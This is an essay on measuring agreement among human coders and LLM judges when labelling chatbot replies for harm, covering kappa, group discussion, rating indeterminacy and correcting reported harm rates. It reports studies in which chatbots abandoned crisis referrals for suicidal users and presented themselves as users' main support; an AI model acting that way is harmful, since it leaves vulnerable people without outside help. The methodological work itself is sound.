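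The team did calculate kappa at this stage, but between human labels and the model's. It ranged from .75 to .91 on 100 messages from each main category. Ammari and colleagues describe this as a test of whether a finished codebook works for an annotator that didn't help write it. The test is sensible and goes beyond the consistency within one team that Cascio's approach aims for, but it can't replace a comparison between people. Where kappa was .75, readers can't tell how many of the disagreements came from the model's mistakes and how many from inconsistent human labels. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* also reports that the model's written reasons helped the researchers adjudicate disagreements with it. If they changed any human labels in response before calculating kappa, the result would overstate the agreement.

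Exchanging reasons doesn't always improve a definition. *Ways of Qualitative Coding* (Zade, Chinh and colleagues, 2019) compared four ways of resolving disagreements in a small case study. Open discussion made coders concentrate on the item in dispute, while seeing kappa values led them to compare the definitions of their codes. Ammari's weekly question guards against focusing too narrowly on the item by making coders ask what they can learn about the rule from each disagreement. Halpin also warns that coders may reach consensus by taking turns giving in, or by deferring to whoever is more senior or feels more strongly.

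Readers can learn things from a good record of decisions that they can't learn from a coefficient. If a team records that it counted warm replies as safe even when they overlooked a hint of suicide, a clinician can object to that rule, which wouldn't be visible from a kappa of .90. But teams often don't publish such records. *Developing Shared Ways of Seeing Data* (Clarke et al., 2023) finds that few studies explain how their analysts came to interpret the data alike. To judge a record, readers also need to know how many items the coders disputed, because a team could publish a few well-argued examples whether it disputed 20 items or 600.

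Even a detailed record can't show that coders applied the rules in the same way to items they never discussed. Ammari's appendix contains a few signs of inconsistent coding. Every message was supposed to get one label, but "isnt it B? Not sure" is an example of both checking one's understanding and expressing confusion, which belong to different main categories. In a worked example of how the team settled disagreements, they classed a student's message telling ChatGPT that the answer is A as repairing the conversation. Elsewhere in the codebook, the same message, with its spelling corrected, is an example of frustration. These could be mistakes in compiling the appendix rather than in the labels. But repair and frustration are separate predictors in the study's models, so the results could change if coders also confused them in the data. Having each coder relabel some messages without seeing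 the earlier labels would show how common the problem is.

A split-coding team can run a similar check on the replies nobody flagged. Delve recommends that coders randomly review each other's work from time to time. In the running example, the team discussed 80 replies and left 920 with one reader's label. A second coder could label a random 100 of those 920 without seeing the first label. Even if she agreed with all 100 labels, she might still disagree with up to about 25 of the 920, at the usual 95% confidence level. Although 25 is a small share of 920, it is large compared with the 60 replies that the team reported as harmful.

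### When coders read different models

The way a team divides its items can make two models that behave identically appear different. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 replies come from an old model and 500 from a new one, and the two sets are equally harmful. Coder A is stricter than coder B, and marks 6% of comparable replies as harmful while B marks 3%.

If A reads all the old model's replies and B reads all the new model's, A will mark about 30 as harmful and B about 15. The team will report that the new model halved harmful replies. The difference passes a standard significance test (p is about .02) because the test doesn't account for A and B judging by different standards. Labelling more replies from each model would make the false result look more certain.

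Two coders may disagree without finding out in their meetings. If coder A is sure that a reply that overlooks a warning sign is harmful, and coder B is sure that it isn't, neither will flag such a reply for discussion. They could discover the disagreement in the joint first batch, but only if it includes such a reply and someone asks about it.

The team can avoid the false difference by assigning replies at random. Randomising separately within each model is even better, so that A and B each read 250 replies from each model. A will then mark about 15 from each model and B about seven or eight, giving both models an expected rate of 4.5%. The coders should also not know which model wrote each reply, since a coder who expects the new model to be safer may judge it more leniently.

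The overall rate still depends on who did the coding. Two coders as strict as A would report 6%, and two as lenient as B would report 3%. Random assignment gives both models the same mixture of standards, but the team can't use it to determine which rate is closer to the truth, or whether 4.5% is right. If the models do differ, the measured gap will be the average of the gaps that A and B would each have found. Those gaps can be quite different if, for example, only A counts overlooked warning signs and the old model overlooks more of them.

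Random assignment also lets a team compare its coders without double coding. If the coders received similar replies, a large difference in their harm rates suggests that one is stricter. But the comparison is weak when harm is rare. If four coders read 250 replies each, one might mark 15 as harmful and another eight, and that gap could easily arise by chance (p is about .14). Similar rates don't prove that coders agree, either. One coder might mark only replies that encourage self-harm while another marks only replies that overlook a warning sign, and both could mark 5% of their replies.

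### A study that combined the methods

*From Reliance to Overreliance* shows that a team can discuss its codebook and measure agreement in the same project. It analysed 114 conversations between 110 adults and companion chatbots on Character.AI and Replika. The codebook had 14 codes for signs of emotional overreliance, such as depending on the chatbot for comfort, and 35 for harms connected with the relationship.

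Five researchers first tried the codebook on five transcripts chosen because many codes applied to them. They coded independently in two rounds and discussed their disagreements after each. In the main round, three to five of them labelled each transcript independently. Afterwards they saw everyone's codes together and could accept or dispute them. The team kept the codes that had majority support.

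The order matters because the team calculated Krippendorff's alpha from the labels made before the review. Alpha could be calculated for 36 of the 49 codes, with a median of .76, and it was below .60 for only two. The other 13 codes, all for relational harms, didn't apply to anything in the final data. The study reports how common these behaviours were, including signs of overreliance in 63.2% of conversations, so its readers had good reason to want evidence of how well the coders agreed. But getting that evidence required three to five people to read each transcript, which for a corpus of 12,726 user turns means roughly 38,000 to 64,000 readings of a turn.

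The median alpha is less reliable than it looks because it gives every code equal weight. One of the 36 codes appears 608 times in the final labels, but nine appear only once, so the alphas for those nine are probably based on very few positive labels. The study also reports a median raw agreement of 76.5%, which doesn't fit the alphas. For yes-or-no labels, that level of agreement between pairs of coders would limit alpha to about .53, so the raw figure must come from a different set of turns or a different way of counting.

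The majority rule also made codes harder to keep in some transcripts than in others, because the number of coders depended on who was available. A code needed two votes out of three, three out of four or three out of five. Suppose each coder has a 60% chance of noticing a behaviour. Before any review, the code would win a majority 65% of the time with three coders, 48% with four and 68% with five. The review could reduce this difference, because a coder who missed the behaviour might accept the code after seeing a colleague's label. But coders might also accept a label just because others had chosen it, so the final labels no longer represent independent judgements.

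## What discussion does to labels

When coders discuss a disputed reply and settle on a label, their labels become more alike, but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose three raters each label 80% of replies correctly, independently of one another. A majority vote is right about 90% of the time, and all three agree on 52% of the replies. Now suppose the first rater announces her label, and each of the others copies it half the time without asking for a reason. Each rater is still right 80% of the time, and all three agree on 72% of the replies, but the majority vote is right only 82% of the time, because a rater who copies the first rater's mistake no longer helps outvote it.

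In a real discussion people also give reasons, and a good reason can correct a mistake made by most of the group. To learn which effect is larger, researchers need to count how many labels changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. This requires items with known correct answers, which are seldom available for harm labels. The direct evidence on accuracy therefore comes from other tasks, while studies of toxicity and similar judgements mostly show how far people converged.

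### Discussion when there is a right answer

In three experiments, crowd workers judged whether a sentence supports the claim that a person lived in a certain place. Official annotation rules determine the correct answer, but they are harder to apply than they look. For example, a national official counts as having lived in her country, but a city official doesn't count as having lived in her city.

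In the earliest experiment, *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016), each worker answered a question, wrote a justification, read another worker's argument for the opposite answer and could then switch. The workers never talked to each other directly. Workers who only answered were right 59% of the time, compared with 71% for those who went through all the steps. More than half of that gain was there before the second group read any counterargument, since 66% of their initial answers were already correct. Having to justify an answer may make people think harder, although Drapeau and colleagues couldn't rule out that the two groups differed in other ways.

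The complete system reached 84% accuracy on 20 difficult sentences, compared with 58% for a majority vote at the same cost. Adding workers beyond the first three or four didn't improve the vote, because most workers made the same mistake. Discussion gave workers in the minority a chance to persuade the others. But the best version of the system also kept only workers who had written relatively complex justifications in training, so some of the gain came from choosing better workers.

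Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018), in *Cicero*, replaced the stored arguments with live chat between two workers who had given opposite answers. They first taught the workers to recognise a good justification and gave each annotation rule a short name to cite while arguing. Average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for their own version of MicroTalk. On a word puzzle with about seven to ten possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%, though only 12 workers did the puzzle and the researchers had checked beforehand that each question had one best answer. In a dispute over such a puzzle, one worker can point out what the other missed, but when two clinicians disagree about whether a chatbot should ask every sad user about suicide, there may be no such oversight to point out.

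Live discussions were also slow, taking an average of 225 seconds of worker time each, while reading a counterargument and reconsidering took 14 seconds. The team with 1,000 replies would therefore need five hours of worker time to discuss the 80 it had flagged.

Workers might also improve just by looking at an item twice. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues tested this by having some workers reconsider their answers alone and others after seeing how their group had voted. Neither group's new answers were detectably more accurate than workers' first answers. Answers given after discussion were more accurate than all of these. The test used only 25 sentences with known answers, and the two comparison groups had 26 and 24 workers. The researchers also left out answers that workers had changed to "irresolvable", which probably removed some of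 the hardest cases and made discussion look better than it was.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that discussion can make labels more accurate when people have a written rule to argue from. This finding should apply best to harm labels that are based on a policy, such as whether a reply names a method of suicide.

Two of the experiments also tested assumptions behind split coding, with less encouraging results. One assumption is that meetings teach coders to label the replies they never discuss. Chen and colleagues gave workers a few new sentences to label alone afterwards. Workers who had discussed earlier sentences were right 73.9% of the time, compared with 69.3% for those who had only read counterarguments and 66.7% for those who had done neither. With this number of workers, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

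The team also needs its coders to flag the right replies. Schaekermann and colleagues asked workers to predict whether others would agree with each of their answers. Their predictions were 61% accurate for the sentences about places, where guessing would score 50%, and no better than chance for judgments of whether product reviews were sarcastic. In both tasks, they were worse at spotting items people disagreed about than items people agreed about. Coders who wrote a codebook together should do better than strangers, but the team can't assume that the 920 replies they didn't flag are undisputed.

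### Discussion when there is no answer key

The sarcasm task was there because it had no agreed definition to appeal to. Schaekermann and colleagues chose 40 short Amazon reviews on which five earlier annotators had split three to two. The procedure was the same for both tasks:

1. Workers labelled the items alone and highlighted the words that supported their answers.
2. The system formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two.
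3. The groups discussed the item by text chat, under pseudonyms, in two rounds that started an hour apart.
4. Each worker then privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable".

A group resolved a case only if all its members chose the same one of the two labels. Of 136 groups that began split two to one, about half (either 63 or 73, based on the reported test statistic) settled on the majority's label. The rest either adopted the dissenter's label or didn't resolve the case.

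Groups were less likely to resolve a case if members blamed a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence, or called the case subjective. If everyone in a group called it subjective, the odds of resolution were about one-ninth of the odds if nobody did. But workers gave these explanations after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree on it.

Groups split two against one had about half the odds of resolving a case as groups that had lost a member and were split one against one. Groups in which everyone wrote a similar amount also resolved fewer cases. This surprised the researchers, who note that people usually think balanced participation helps discussion. On the sentences about places, balanced groups were also less likely to reach the right answer when they did resolve a case. One explanation is that a worker with a decisive argument writes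 most of the messages and the others concede. On sarcasm, nobody can tell whether the person who wrote most persuaded the others by being right or by persisting.

Once the analysis accounted for these factors, sarcasm cases were no less likely to be resolved than sentences about places. People can therefore agree on an answer to a question that has no official one, so their agreement doesn't show that an official answer exists. Participants also had a financial reason to agree, because the researchers had promised a bonus when everyone in a group voted for the correct answer.

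*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) examined how discussion can affect the labels of people who take no part in it. Raters scored 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages for toxicity. Each rater marked a range of acceptable scores instead of a single point. The researchers measured disagreement by how little the ranges overlapped, after allowing for their width. Separate groups of two or three people discussed items they had rated differently and proposed guidelines for future raters. New raters then rated the items using those guidelines.

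On the 10% of items with the most initial disagreement, disagreement fell by 22.2% for word similarity and 11.2% for toxicity when new raters used the guidelines. Social pressure can't explain the result, because the new raters hadn't talked to anyone. But it covers only five of the 50 items in each task, with five raters per item. Items chosen for high disagreement also tend to show less of it when new people rate them, even if nothing else changes. Chen and Zhang had no group re-rate the items under the original instructions to measure this effect. Disagreement on these items didn't fall significantly in a group given added context, but that group is a weak comparison because added context tended to raise disagreement overall.

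Across all 50 items in each task, the guidelines had no significant effect, and average disagreement rose slightly. On the most disputed word pairs, the guidelines also made individual raters less certain, perhaps because raters considered meanings they would otherwise have ignored. A team that writes a rule to settle its five worst cases should therefore check how the rule affects labels for the other replies.

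The effect on toxicity may have been smaller because part of the disagreement came from different standards. Chen and Zhang suggest that such disagreements may be harder to resolve, though two tasks can't establish this. The guidelines show some of the difficulty. One said that statements about policies, as opposed to people, aren't toxic, which a rater can apply easily. Another said that condescending statements probably are toxic, but the rater still has to decide what is condescending.

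Even the clear rule reflects the group's decision on a question of values. A different group might have decided that an attack on a policy protecting a minority is toxic, and new raters could have followed that rule just as consistently. For value-laden items, lower disagreement after discussion is therefore evidence that people can follow the group's rule, but not that the group chose the right one.

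Discussion may also be more worthwhile when the items need more interpretation. In *Different Researchers, Different Results?* (2023), Ortloff, Fassl and colleagues had 65 students, mostly in small groups, and seven researchers code data about computer security advice. Some coded survey answers that named pieces of advice, which the team considered simple. Others coded interviews about why people trust advice and whether it is realistic, which the team considered complex. The results suggested that interaction between coders helps more with complex data.

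For chatbot replies, "Does the reply give a crisis-line number?" resembles the simple data, and "Does the reply encourage dependence on the chatbot?" resembles the complex data. It makes sense to spend most of the meeting on questions like the second. But different students coded the two kinds of data, in different years, so differences between the students may explain some of the contrast. The study also measured how similar the coders' results were, not whether they were correct, because open-ended coding has no answer key.

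### Conformity, seniority and lost readings

Bad arguments can change people's minds too. In an early version of MicroTalk, bad arguments led almost as many workers to abandon a correct answer as good arguments led to abandon a wrong one. Drapeau and colleagues later compared workers' counterarguments with expert ones they wrote themselves. Workers changed their answers 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading an expert's, but the changes prompted by experts were no more likely to end at the right answer. In a coding team, the most articulate member could sway the labels in the same way.

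Schaekermann and colleagues looked for groupthink, which they describe as suppressing dissent to agree with the group. They argue that their procedure discouraged it because groups were about equally likely to end with the majority's label as not. This isn't a strong test, because nobody knows how often the majority should have won on those items. In the half of groups that did end with the majority's label, some dissenters could have been persuaded and others could have given in. Failing to find a difference between the two outcomes in 136 groups also doesn't show that they were equally common.

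Halpin's warning that coders may defer to whoever is more senior is plausible, but these experiments neither confirm it nor show how often it happens. The workers in Schaekermann's study were strangers using pseudonyms, and their careers didn't depend on one another, unlike those of a doctoral student who disagrees with her supervisor about a reply. The studies' good results may depend on anonymity, which a research team meeting in person doesn't have.

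Coders who have reached agreement may also be too sure of it. Schaekermann and colleagues cite Nemeth's finding that requiring juries to reach a unanimous verdict led to more conflict and more changes of mind, but also to greater confidence in the verdict. They also cite Kiesler and Sproull's finding that time limits tend to reduce the number of arguments people exchange and to polarise the discussion. This is a risk for a team that goes through 80 replies in an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each.

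Coders can lose useful information even when they sincerely agree. Schaekermann and colleagues quote the philosopher Solomon's argument that dissenting positions are often tied to particular data or insights that a group loses when it forms a consensus. If one coder out of four recognises a phrase as an insult used against her own community, the other three may outvote or persuade her, and the reply will be labelled safe. The loss is greatest where several readings are defensible. Schouten and colleagues' annotators judged this to be true of many of the comments they re-examined.

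### Safeguards

The simplest protection is for every coder to label privately before the meeting. This prevents coders from copying each other's labels and gives the team a record of what each person thought at the start. Coders probably lose little by waiting to hear the arguments. Drapeau and colleagues showed workers the arguments for both sides before their first answer, and in initial tests this didn't make them more likely to answer correctly. Coders should also choose their final labels privately, as Schaekermann's workers did, so that anyone still unconvinced doesn't have to say so in front of the group.

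Each coder should write down her reason before the meeting, including the codebook rule she relied on. Writing the reason may in itself improve the label, as it seems to have done in MicroTalk. It also brings the arguments of quiet or junior coders into the discussion. If the team circulates the reasons without names, coders will find it harder to defer to whoever wrote them.

The team should keep the original labels alongside the final ones so that it can count how often each coder changed a label. Suppose a supervisor and a student disagreed on 40 replies, and the student switched to the supervisor's label on 36. The supervisor may be the better coder, or the student may have been deferring. Planting some replies whose correct labels are known among the disputed ones would help to distinguish the two, because a student who defers will also switch when the supervisor is wrong.

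Finally, coders need permission to finish without agreeing. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, allowed this when they labelled 1,954 short audio clips in English and Spanish for toxicity. Three annotators per language worked through three stages:

1. Each annotator labelled the clips "Yes", "No" or "Cannot say", and the researchers took the majority label.
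2. Each annotator reviewed the majority labels alone and flagged any she disagreed with. Clips with three different answers went forward automatically.
3. The annotators for that language discussed the flagged clips. The person who had flagged a clip explained why, and the group agreed on a label or recorded "No consensus".

The annotators used "Cannot say" when they agreed that nobody could tell, for example because a clip contained an insult that might have been a joke. "No consensus" meant that they still disagreed about the answer. A team labelling chatbot replies would want the same distinction, since more context might settle a "Cannot say" case but not a "No consensus" one.

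The annotators were unanimous on 66% of the clips at first. They flagged 7% for discussion, and ended with 40 clips marked "Cannot say" and only eight marked "No consensus". Because the annotators used these labels instead of forcing every clip into "Yes" or "No", Bell and colleagues could test toxicity classifiers separately on ambiguous clips. Two of the four classifiers raised false alarms on those clips, and the other two raised none.

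Annotators could still conform to the majority under this procedure. On 32% of the clips, two annotators outvoted the third, and in roughly 80% of those cases nobody challenged the result. Many of the outvoted annotators had probably made a mistake and were glad to see it corrected, but others may have decided that a two-to-one vote wasn't worth contesting. Asking them to choose between "I made a mistake" and "I still disagree, but let it stand" would distinguish these cases with one extra click. The first labels weren't fully independent either, because the annotators met often during that stage to discuss difficult cases and refine the guidelines.

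Bell's first labels show disagreement on about a third of the clips, but only 0.4% have a final label of "No consensus". The final labels alone would suggest that people almost never disagree about toxicity, so publishing both sets lets readers see how much the discussion reduced disagreement. A team can also include the unresolved cases in its results by reporting a range. If it marks 60 of its 1,000 replies harmful and can't agree on 12 others, it can report a harm rate of 6.0 to 7.2%.

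### Why agreement after discussion is not reliability

Some studies report an agreement coefficient calculated after the annotators have discussed their differences. In *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025), which labelled sentences from reviews of scientific papers, two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of .60 on 300 sentences before discussion and .92 afterwards. The paper rightly reports both figures, but only the .60 is evidence of reliability.

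A coefficient estimates reliability only if the raters worked separately. After a discussion meant to remove disagreements, high agreement mainly shows that the raters finished the discussion. The two raters in the earlier example disagreed on 30 of 1,000 replies and had a kappa of .56. If they settle 25 of those disagreements, their kappa will rise to about .92, even if they settle each one by tossing a coin.

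The peer-review study also shows that agreement after discussion can greatly overstate how consistently annotators will label new items on their own. Its annotators began with a trial set of 50 sentences. After they discussed their disagreements, the highest kappa for any pair was .83. The team then gave 300 new sentences to the two people who had agreed best, and their initial kappa was .60. Part of the drop may be chance, since 50 sentences is a small sample and the team had picked its best pair.

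A team can measure the reliability of labels reached by discussion if it treats the group as the rater. Four coders could split into two pairs, label the same 100 replies privately, and then settle disagreements within each pair without speaking to the other pair. Agreement between the pairs' final labels would estimate how much the result depends on which coders took part. If the final labels match, another pair from the same team would probably reach them too. If the members of each pair agree on nearly everything after discussion, but the two pairs label half of the disputed replies differently, discussion has made each pair consistent without giving the team a shared standard.

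## Human labels as the standard for automated judges

Few teams can pay people to read 100,000 chatbot replies, so people label a sample, the team scores an automated judge against those labels, and the judge labels the rest. The published harm rate then depends almost entirely on the judge's labels for replies that no person has read.

A team can find some of a judge's faults without more human labels. Haldar and Hockenmaier, in *Rating Roulette*, found that language models often gave the same text different scores from one run to the next. A team can test for this by running its judge twice. Faults in the reference labels are harder to notice, because the team uses those labels to decide what counts as a mistake.

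### How a fault in the labels reaches the harm rate

Suppose the coders share the blind spot described earlier, and 60 of 1,000 replies are harmful. The coders mark the 40 with dangerous statements but pass the 20 that overlook a hint of suicidal thoughts. The team then tests two judges. Judge A marks the same 40 replies as the coders, and judge B marks all 60. Measured against the coders' labels, A is perfect, while B seems to raise 20 false alarms and gets a kappa of .79. The team therefore picks A and runs it on 100,000 replies with the same mix of harms. The team reports a harm rate of 4% instead of 6%, and 2,000 harmful replies count as safe.

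Scattered mistakes in the reference labels have the opposite effect. Suppose the coders catch all 60 harmful replies but carelessly mark 19 safe ones as harmful too. A perfect judge would flag only the 60, so it would seem to miss 19 of 79. Its measured sensitivity, the share of harmful replies it catches, would be 76%, and the team might reject a judge that had made no errors. A majority vote would remove most of these mistakes but would not correct the blind spot.

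### When more than one label is acceptable

Both examples assume that each reply has one right label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when more than one label is defensible, a condition they call rating indeterminacy. Most studies use a forced choice, in which each rater must pick one label. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater marks every label she finds reasonable. For a yes-or-no question about harm, she can mark "harmful", "safe" or both.

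A forced choice can hide a large difference between two replies. Suppose 100 raters label each of these:

| | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Picked "harmful" | 30 | 30 |
| Picked "safe" and would reject "harmful" | 70 | 42 |
| Picked "safe" but would also accept "harmful" | 0 | 28 |
| Find "harmful" a reasonable label | 30 | 58 |

If the team wants to block any reply that at least half of the raters could reasonably call harmful, it should block only the second reply. The forced-choice labels don't show this difference, because both replies split 30 to 70.

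The same loss of information can make a team pick the wrong judge. For some replies, most raters might accept either label but pick "safe" when they have to choose. Suppose one judge also accepts either label but picks "harmful" when forced to choose, while another accepts only "safe". The second judge matches the raters' forced choices, although only the first accepts both labels as the raters do.

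Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with 11 existing rating tasks and nine commercial language models as judges. The tasks included judging whether one sentence follows from another, how good a summary is and whether a comment is toxic. They picked the best judge according to different agreement measures, then checked how well it did two jobs, deciding which outputs to block and estimating how common a property is. Judges picked by the standard forced-choice method performed as much as 31% worse than judges picked with response sets. (The often-repeated figure of 34% comes from the first version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, which compared five models on a single toxicity dataset.)

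The judges resolved doubtful cases very differently. When judging whether summaries were fluent, some models that had picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one about 10% of the time, and others 53% of the time. On that task, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a judge by one forced-choice measure led to an estimate of the share of fluent summaries that was off by 28 percentage points more than the best judge's. But on one of the sentence tasks, choosing by Cohen's kappa still led to the judge with the least bias, so the 31% is a worst case and the usual method sometimes does no damage.

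The experiment's main weakness is that nobody collected response sets from people. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers assumed various probabilities that a person who picked one label would also have accepted the other, and took the range of those probabilities from the models. They also used the same probability for every item in a task, though a person is surely more likely to accept both labels for a borderline reply than for a recipe. The study makes a good case that forced choices can mislead a team when people and judges handle doubtful cases differently, but how often they differ in this way is still an open question, especially for harm, since toxicity was the only harm among the tasks.

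The remedies take little enough work that a team needn't wait for the answer. It can add a third option for replies where both labels are defensible and tell raters always to use it in that case, or it can ask for both kinds of answer on part of the sample. In the experiments, 100 items with both kinds of answer were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets. Neither remedy suits replies that the codebook already settles, because a coder who would accept either label for such a reply hasn't applied the codebook.

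### Agreeing with people as well as they agree with each other

A team also needs to decide how good a judge has to be. Many say that a judge is good enough if it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. This rule makes sense if the coders' and the judge's errors are all unrelated. For example, if each coder is right on 80% of yes-or-no labels, two coders will agree on 68% of the items. A judge must be right at least 80% of the time to match that rate, so a judge that passes is at least as accurate as one more coder.

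Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, applied this rule in an audit of the treatments that language models recommend for mental health problems. They wrote 19 case descriptions, each in the voice of a clinician, a caregiver and the patient, and collected 35,055 answers from 41 models. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, listed every treatment or resource named in each answer and classed the answer's stance towards it as recommended, neutral, advised against or mixed. It also recorded whether the answer included advice to consult a professional and whether it included a disclaimer, such as not being a doctor.

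The check on this judge was more careful than most:

1. The team wrote the judge's prompt with the help of examples it had annotated, tried it on 19 other responses and froze it.
2. Coders practised on two batches of ten difficult responses, with minimum levels of agreement set in advance.
3. Two of eight coders independently labelled each of 100 development responses. The team studied the errors and revised the coding guide.
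4. Two of the eight labelled each of 200 test responses with the final guide, and the team compared their labels with the judge's once.

The last two steps matter because a team that rewrites its guide and then reports agreement on the same responses is partly measuring how well it patched those particular cases. Here the final figures come from responses that played no part in the revision. They were as follows, in Krippendorff's alpha:

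| Question | Coders with each other | Judge with coders |
|---|---|---|
| Did the answer advise against the treatment? | .84 | .83 |
| Which of the four stances did it take? | .61 | .67 |
| Did it urge the user to consult a professional? | .39 | .44 |
| Did it carry a disclaimer? | .79 | .70 |

The first row is a strong result. The coders agreed well with each other, the judge agreed with them about as well, and Flathers and colleagues had chosen this question in advance as their main outcome. The result supports the audit's finding that models advised against the treatment in 8.8% of nearly half a million mentions.

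The alpha for the binary label gives less support to the count of treatments that models recommended. The label combines recommended, neutral and mixed mentions, so the alpha excludes disagreements among those three. Flathers and colleagues justify combining them because users may take any mention as an endorsement. Recommended mentions make up 91.2% of the total on the binary label and 85.3% on the four-way label. The second figure measures how often models actually recommended a treatment, but it rests on the four-way classification, for which the coders' alpha was only .61.

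The judge's higher alpha on the four stances doesn't mean it is more accurate than the coders. If one coder uses "neutral" often and another rarely, a judge that uses it at a rate between theirs will agree with each of them more than they agree with each other. Such a judge is typical of the coders, but it may still be wrong where most of them are wrong.

The question about consulting a professional shows how easy the rule can be to pass. The judge passed with agreement of .44 against .39, but it flagged 85% of the responses while the coders flagged 74%. The reported percentages imply that the judge flagged about 95% of the responses that a coder had flagged and about 56% of those that a coder had not. A second coder would have flagged about 44% of the latter. The judge therefore flagged responses more readily than a typical coder, and its agreement was still higher because most responses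 were flagged. Because one judge labels all 35,055 answers, nothing offsets this tendency, and the audit's finding that 85% of them urged the user to consult a professional is probably too high by the coders' standard.

On disclaimers, the judge's alpha was .70, below the coders' .79. Whether that is "comparable" depends on a margin, which the acceptance rule didn't include. A team can set a margin in advance, for example by requiring that the judge's alpha be no more than .05 below the coders'. It should also compute an interval for the difference, accounting for clustering. The 2,924 treatment mentions that the coders judged in the audit's test set came from only 200 responses, and mentions in the same response tend to be similarly easy or hard to judge.

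None of these figures can reveal errors that the judge and the coders share. The coders belonged to the study team, and the judge's prompt grew out of the team's own examples, so both sets of labels started from the team's understanding of what "advised against" means. The judge had also labelled the corpus before the team revised the coding guide, so the revisions could change only the coders' labels. If any revision brought the coders' rules closer to the judge's labelling, agreement on the test set would rise without the judge's labels getting any better. Testing on new responses doesn't prevent this, because the coders apply the revised rules to those responses too. A better check would be to have two clinicians from outside the team label the 200 test responses using a plain definition of each stance.

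The coders also saw each response with the treatments that the judge had found already highlighted, though not the judge's stances. They could list any treatments that the judge had missed, and they listed 64, which gives the reported recall of 98%. But people probably read the unhighlighted parts of a text less carefully. Giving some coders unmarked responses and asking them to list every treatment would show whether the true recall is lower.

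### One coder and a cut-off of .60

A team with only one human coder can't compare the judge with agreement between humans. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* used a fixed cut-off instead. The study ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down every suggestion of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject. After each chatbot reply, one language model, Mistral Small, decided whether the reply still contained a referral, which determined what the simulated user said next. A second model, Grok 4.3, later coded the replies on a long list of fields.

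The researchers drew 111 replies to check the second judge and used the first 11 for training. A single coder labeled the other 100 without seeing the judge's codes or the chatbot's name. The researchers kept only fields with a kappa above .60, and the ten fields in the analysis had kappas from .68 to .88. The fields they left out included the type of person or service a reply referred the user to (.54) and whether a reply accepted the user's wish to talk only to the chatbot (.28).

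Dropping a field with a kappa of .28 is better than publishing its numbers, but it changes what the study can conclude. One of the main findings is that chatbots which gave up on referrals sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support. That is worrying, and it would be more worrying if the same chatbots also told users that they needn't talk to anybody else. The dropped field covered that behaviour, so the study can't show whether they did. Behaviours that take the most judgement to recognise are the most likely to fail such a cut-off, so those that remain may lean towards simple ones, such as giving the name of a crisis line. A reader who sees only the results could assume that the missing behaviour is rare.

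A kappa of .28 also doesn't show why the judge and the coder disagreed. Either may have misread the replies, or the definition may have been too hard for anyone to apply. There is some reason to suspect the definition, because a reply such as "We can keep talking" doesn't count as accepting the user's wish unless it also frames the chatbot as the user's source of support, which is a separate field and itself a judgement call. A second human coder would have let the researchers tell these explanations apart. If two people had agreed at .85 on this field, the judge would be at fault and people could have labelled a sample of replies by hand, but if they had also agreed at only .28, the field would need a new definition.

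The cut-off is less exact than it looks, because on 100 evenly mixed yes-or-no judgements a kappa of .60 has a 95% interval of about .44 to .76. With a different 100 replies, the field at .54 could well have passed and one of the kept fields could have failed. Chance also tends to raise the kappas of fields that pass, so they would probably drop a little on new replies. Flathers and colleagues avoided this bias by naming their main outcome beforehand.

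The human check covered only the 11 chatbots that the researchers tested first. The other six include the newer version in each of the five old-and-new pairs, so the finding that newer versions urged outside help less often relies on a judge that nobody had compared with a person on those versions' replies. The finding that newer versions stopped making referrals sooner is better supported. It relies on Mistral Small's labels for a simple question, which matched Grok 4.3's on 98.6% of replies. Two judges can share a mistake, but Grok's labels for that question had passed the human check. The average number of refusals before a chatbot stopped making referrals also ranged from 0.01 to 9.94, a wider gap than any plausible rate of judging errors would produce.

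### Correcting the reported harm rate

A team that knows how often its judge errs can correct the total, just as it can for a human rater. Besides sensitivity it needs the specificity, the share of safe replies that the judge leaves unmarked. Suppose 2% of replies are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of .80 and a specificity of .98. Among 1,000 replies it catches 16 of the 20 harmful ones and wrongly flags 19.6 of the 980 safe ones, on average. It therefore reports 35.6 in 1,000, or 3.56%. The formula that undoes this is:

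true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (.0356 + .98 − 1) / (.80 + .98 − 1) = .0156 / .78 = .02.

Without the correction, the judge also distorts comparisons between models. If an older model's true rate is 4%, the same judge reports 5.12% for it. The new model's true rate is half the older model's, but its reported rate is only 30% lower, because both reported rates include nearly the same number of false alarms.

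The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity when harm is rare. The table keeps the reported rate at 3.56% and the sensitivity at .80:

| Specificity | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|
| .96 | Below zero |
| .97 | 0.7% |
| .98 | 2.0% |
| .99 | 3.2% |
| 1.00 | 4.5% |

If the team estimates the specificity from 200 safe replies, the estimate has a margin of error of about two percentage points, which covers the whole range in the table. The team would need about 3,000 safe replies to get within half a point. Uncertainty about the sensitivity matters less here. If the judge caught 16 of 20 harmful replies, the interval for its sensitivity would run from .58 to .92, and the corrected rate would range only from 2.8% to 1.7%.

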